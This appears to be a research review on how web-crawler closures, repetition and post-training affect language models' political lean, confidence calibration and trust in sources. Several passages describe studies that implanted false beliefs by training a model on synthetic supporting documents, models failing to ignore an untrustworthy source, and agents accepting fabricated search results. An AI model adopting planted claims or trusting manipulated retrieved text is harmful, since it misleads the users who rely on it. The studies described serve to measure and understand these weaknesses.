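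On contested subjects, rules like the Swiss charter call for balance rather than support for a particular policy, so they should mostly affect how often a model takes a side. The WildChat result shows how large that effect can be. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the rise in neutral answers to GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides, which the Llama model learned by imitation without being shown any rules.

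A model that gives a neutral first answer may still favor one side in a longer conversation. Elbouanani and colleagues tested four assistants before any extra training. On the first turn, the assistants accepted 40.3% of arguments for progressive positions and 7.3% of arguments for conservative ones. By the fifth turn, the figures were 68.4% and 26.7%. All four had been through post-training, which either failed to remove this lean or helped create it. Researchers who look for the effects of closures only in a model's first answer could miss a difference that appears once a user argues back.

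## Confidence on contested questions

Closures could make a model's answers sound more confident even if they leave its political lean unchanged. For example, answers that used to mention that economists disagree about the minimum wage might start presenting one side's findings as settled. How to test for this depends on the kind of question. Evidence could settle the dispute over whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, so on factual questions like this, a model's confidence should match how often it is right. Whether higher pay justifies losing some jobs is a question of values with no correct answer, so researchers can instead test whether a model's answers match the spread of public opinion or describe the competing positions fairly.

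### Disputed facts

Researchers usually score calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group a model's answers by stated confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. If group *i* contains nᵢ of the N answers, the error is

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is 90% confident in 50 of them and gets 40 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 35 right, which is 70%. Each group is off by 10 points, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

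This model's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so it is not overconfident overall. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Models' overconfidence varied between question sets, and in a set with four difficulty levels it rose as the questions got harder.

Models are often overconfident about scientific claims. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had a calibration error of 23.5 points on SciFact, a benchmark of such claims. The error fell to 12.9 points when the researchers instead measured confidence by combining the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning. Much of the error therefore came from how the model reported its confidence, which a change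 in pretraining text would not necessarily affect.

Open scientific questions have no settled answers to grade models against, but experts sometimes record how sure they are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many of its findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) removed the labels from 300 statements and had models restore them. Without web search, the best model got 48.7% right, compared with 36.2% for three people who were not climate experts. All but one of the models rated the statements as more certain than the IPCC had, especially those labeled low or medium confidence. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason longer increased its overestimate from 6% to 21.3%.

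A simpler test counts hedges such as "some researchers think". *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes an automated audit that asks a model about contested topics, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. The audit flags topics where more than 33% of the answers contain no hedge. The test measures caution rather than calibration, since a model that hedged about everything, including settled science, would pass.

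### Disputes of value

Opinion match is easiest to calculate for a question with two answers. If a share *p* of the model's answers and a share *q* of the population favour a policy, the match is

match = 1 − |p − q|

If 60% of the public favours the policy, a model that always favours it scores 0.6, while one that answers at random scores 0.9. A model can therefore score high without having learned anything about opinion.

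*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used a more general version of this measure to compare models with American survey respondents. The models' opinions differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions differ on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback expressed only the dominant view of certain groups. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. OpenAI has since withdrawn that model, but the result is an early sign that post-training can reduce a range of opinion to a single answer.

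*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with a large American survey on 84 policy questions. Asking the model to estimate the whole spread of answers gave more accurate and less overconfident results than having it pose as individual respondents or reading its internal probabilities. But a model that can estimate public opinion may still give one-sided advice.

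Refusals are another complication. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models whether they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump and compared the answers with polls. It counted a model's refusal the same as a poll respondent declining to answer or saying they had not heard enough. Under this method, a model that politely declines to judge politicians matches the public poorly, though many users might prefer such a model.

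Matching the distribution of people's opinions is also an odd goal for an assistant, because a model that backed a policy in six conversations out of ten would give people conflicting advice for no reason. Most users need something closer to a fair account of the positions. *Polistemics* (2026) scores models on how they report political parties' positions from documents. A model loses marks if it merges two opposed positions into a compromise nobody proposed, softens a party's rhetoric or presents a party's reasoning as fact. The right level of confidence depends on the documents, so an answer that passes when the evidence is conclusive can fail with weaker evidence.

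### How often a claim appears

Training on less text about a subject makes a model less accurate about it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

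To check whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, most of which the first model had also got wrong.

BLOOM's results imply a gain of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents. If that rate is constant, losing 58% of the documents on a subject would mean a drop of about 4 points; 58% is the share of neutral news outlets that bar GPTBot. A larger model would not necessarily make up for the loss, since *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

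For well-known facts, the choice of sources seems to matter little. Kandpal and colleagues compared C4 with OpenWebText, a corpus of pages linked on Reddit. The number of documents relevant to each trivia question correlated at 0.96 between the two corpora, so facts common in one tended to be common in the other.

The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence. If a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, it would know less but remain well calibrated. The finding that overconfidence rises with difficulty gives some reason to expect confidence to fall more slowly than accuracy, but a question can be difficult for reasons other than a shortage of text.

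### Copies, consistent errors and corrections

Ten articles that repeat one press release provide less evidence than ten separate investigations, but a model may treat them the same. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people and places, attributed to invented sources. The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. But when the prompt included the same social media account's version twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's.

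The number of copies mattered more than the number of sources. Repeating one account's version shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 percentage points, and adding a copy from a second account shifted it by 34. Naming both accounts above a single copy shifted it by only 6. All of this text was in the prompt, so the results apply more directly to retrieval than to training.

Repetition in training can also lead a model to accept a claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that supported false claims. The model usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of documents worked about as well as training once on 40,000 different ones for plausible claims, but less well for obviously false ones. If a closure removes an original report but leaves many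 rewritten versions, a model could therefore remain just as confident, with nothing in its training text to show that the versions share one origin.

Consistency may matter as much as repetition. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave it 59.0%. When the wrong solutions all followed one false rule, the model gave the correct solution 48.8%, so it no longer favored it.

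Political talking points resemble a consistent false rule more than random mistakes. If this pattern carries over to political text, mistakes that vary from site to site would partly cancel out, but a false claim that many sites repeat in the same form would not. That is a large extrapolation from models with 86 million parameters doing algebra. Even within mathematics, the pattern had an exception. The correct solution got 55.6% against a false rule that corrupted only one step of the calculation.

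Corrections can help only if they are in the corpus. Reliable outlets block crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, so blocking might remove a fact-check while leaving the claim it corrects. This could be one reason Fan and colleagues' filtered model was worse at rejecting deliberately altered claims, but their experiment did not isolate the effect of removing corrections. Correcting a model later in a conversation is also unreliable. When a second model argued for four turns against the false claims that Slocum and colleagues had taught Llama, Llama usually maintained the plausible ones.

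### Whether models learn which sources are reliable

A model that gave more weight to reliable sources would be less affected by a growing share of unreliable text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this. The study replaced famous people's names with aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the same people. One meaningless string of letters marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked statements that contradicted them.

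The team then trained the model on new statements without questions or answers. The model learned more from statements marked with the previously reliable string, even though nothing in the second round rewarded this. The effect was small but statistically significant, and stronger in larger models. It disappeared when the strings no longer predicted which statements were consistent.

In this experiment, a "reliable" source is one that agrees with the rest of the training text, even if it is false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could make false sources appear reliable. If independent newspapers withdraw and the remaining sites mostly repeat one another, agreement becomes a worse guide to accuracy. But the team used only artificial data and did not test whether the effect occurs with ordinary web pages.

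Later tests provide little evidence that this protects large models. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and found no difference in how readily the model accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday wording did make the model accept them somewhat less readily.

One reason may be that developers often leave page addresses out of the training data, so the model cannot tell where the text came from. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that a model given addresses may learn to favour useful sources. But labelling documents by topic helped about as much, so the benefit may come from grouping similar documents rather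 than from information about who wrote them.

Models also make little use of a source's reliability when they read its claims in a prompt. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news outlet had given a different figure. How far the models changed their answers had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability, where 1 would be perfect, and 0.07 with its popularity. When asked to rate the outlets, the models did moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41, so they had some relevant knowledge but barely applied it. Newer and larger models were no better at using reliability, though the study tested nothing newer than GPT-5.

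Models can still have strong preferences between outlets. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on equivalent news stories labelled with different outlets' names. Several models consistently chose certain outlets as having higher journalistic standards. This is compatible with the weak effect of reliability, because choosing between two stories is a different task from revising a number, and a model's favourite outlets may not be the most accurate.

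The models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets, which Khan and colleagues think may reflect the web text the models were all trained on. But two assistants built on the same Llama base model had markedly different preferences, so post-training also affects which outlets a model favours.

### A change that an average hides

A corpus can become more partisan without moving left or right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the hyperpartisan share of the text FineWeb took from politically scored sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025. Suppose these were shares of a whole corpus, with the hyperpartisan text split evenly between two sides. Suppose also that one side's text argues for a policy 90% of the time and against it 10%, that the other side's does the reverse, and that the rest of the corpus argues for and against it equally often.

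| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text that is 90% in favour | 13.85% | 15.5% |
| Text that is 90% against | 13.85% | 15.5% |
| Evenly balanced text | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| Average support for the policy | 50% | 50% |

Average support stays at 50% because the two sides cancel out, but the amount of one-sided text grows by about an eighth (31.0 / 27.7 = 1.12). A test that places the model on a left–right scale, such as the Political Compass Test, could give the same score before and after. In a real corpus, where politically scored sites supply only part of the text, the change would be smaller.

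A change in confidence might appear only when researchers vary the wording of a question. Base models tend to continue a prompt in the same style, so a question about the "death tax" may draw on one side's writing and a question about the "estate tax" on the other's. If both sides' text became more common, each answer could become more confident while the average stayed the same. Researchers could test this by asking every question in both vocabularies, then measuring how far apart the answers are and how often they contain hedges.

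### Why post-training and retrieval may matter more

No study appears to have compared a model's calibration before and after one or more sites restricted their text, so it is only a hypothesis that these restrictions make models overconfident. Researchers could test it by training matched models with and without the restricted text and comparing their confidence as well as their opinions.

There is better evidence that post-training affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that training them as assistants makes their calibration worse even when it makes them more accurate. Scoring rules are part of the problem, because most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points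 on average by guessing. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 on average.

Post-training on example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence, while post-training that rewards preferred answers tends to produce overconfidence, according to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which summarises work by Xie and colleagues. One explanation, from *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), is that a model represents different inputs in similar ways, so rewarding one answer can raise its confidence in others too.

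The chat format adds to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Confidence in some wrong answers was close to zero when they came from the user but as high as 60% when they appeared to come from the model. The training text was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

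Developers can also use post-training to improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) did this for mathematics and multiple-choice questions by using the model's own confidence as the reward, with no loss of accuracy. If this also works on contested questions, developers could correct overconfidence without recovering the withdrawn text. However, the tests used questions with known answers, and policy disputes often have no known answer.

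Retrieval can make up for missing training text more directly. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model depends much less on its training documents when a search finds a relevant page. On the IPCC statements, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. That gain probably overstates how much search improves a model's judgement, because a search could find the IPCC report itself, which prints the confidence label right after each statement.

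Political questions are harder to look up. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that even models with reasoning and web search needed selected fact-checks to judge political claims reliably. *The SMeL Test* (2025) instructed models to ignore an untrustworthy source while summarising two documents, and none fully succeeded.

Retrieval can also go wrong if unreliable pages replace outlets that block retrieval crawlers. In a simulation described in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of the top ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were.

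Search may also help least where a model's training has left gaps. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models used outside information best on the question sets they already answered most accurately. A closure that left a model poorly informed about a dispute could therefore make it worse at judging what it finds when it searches.
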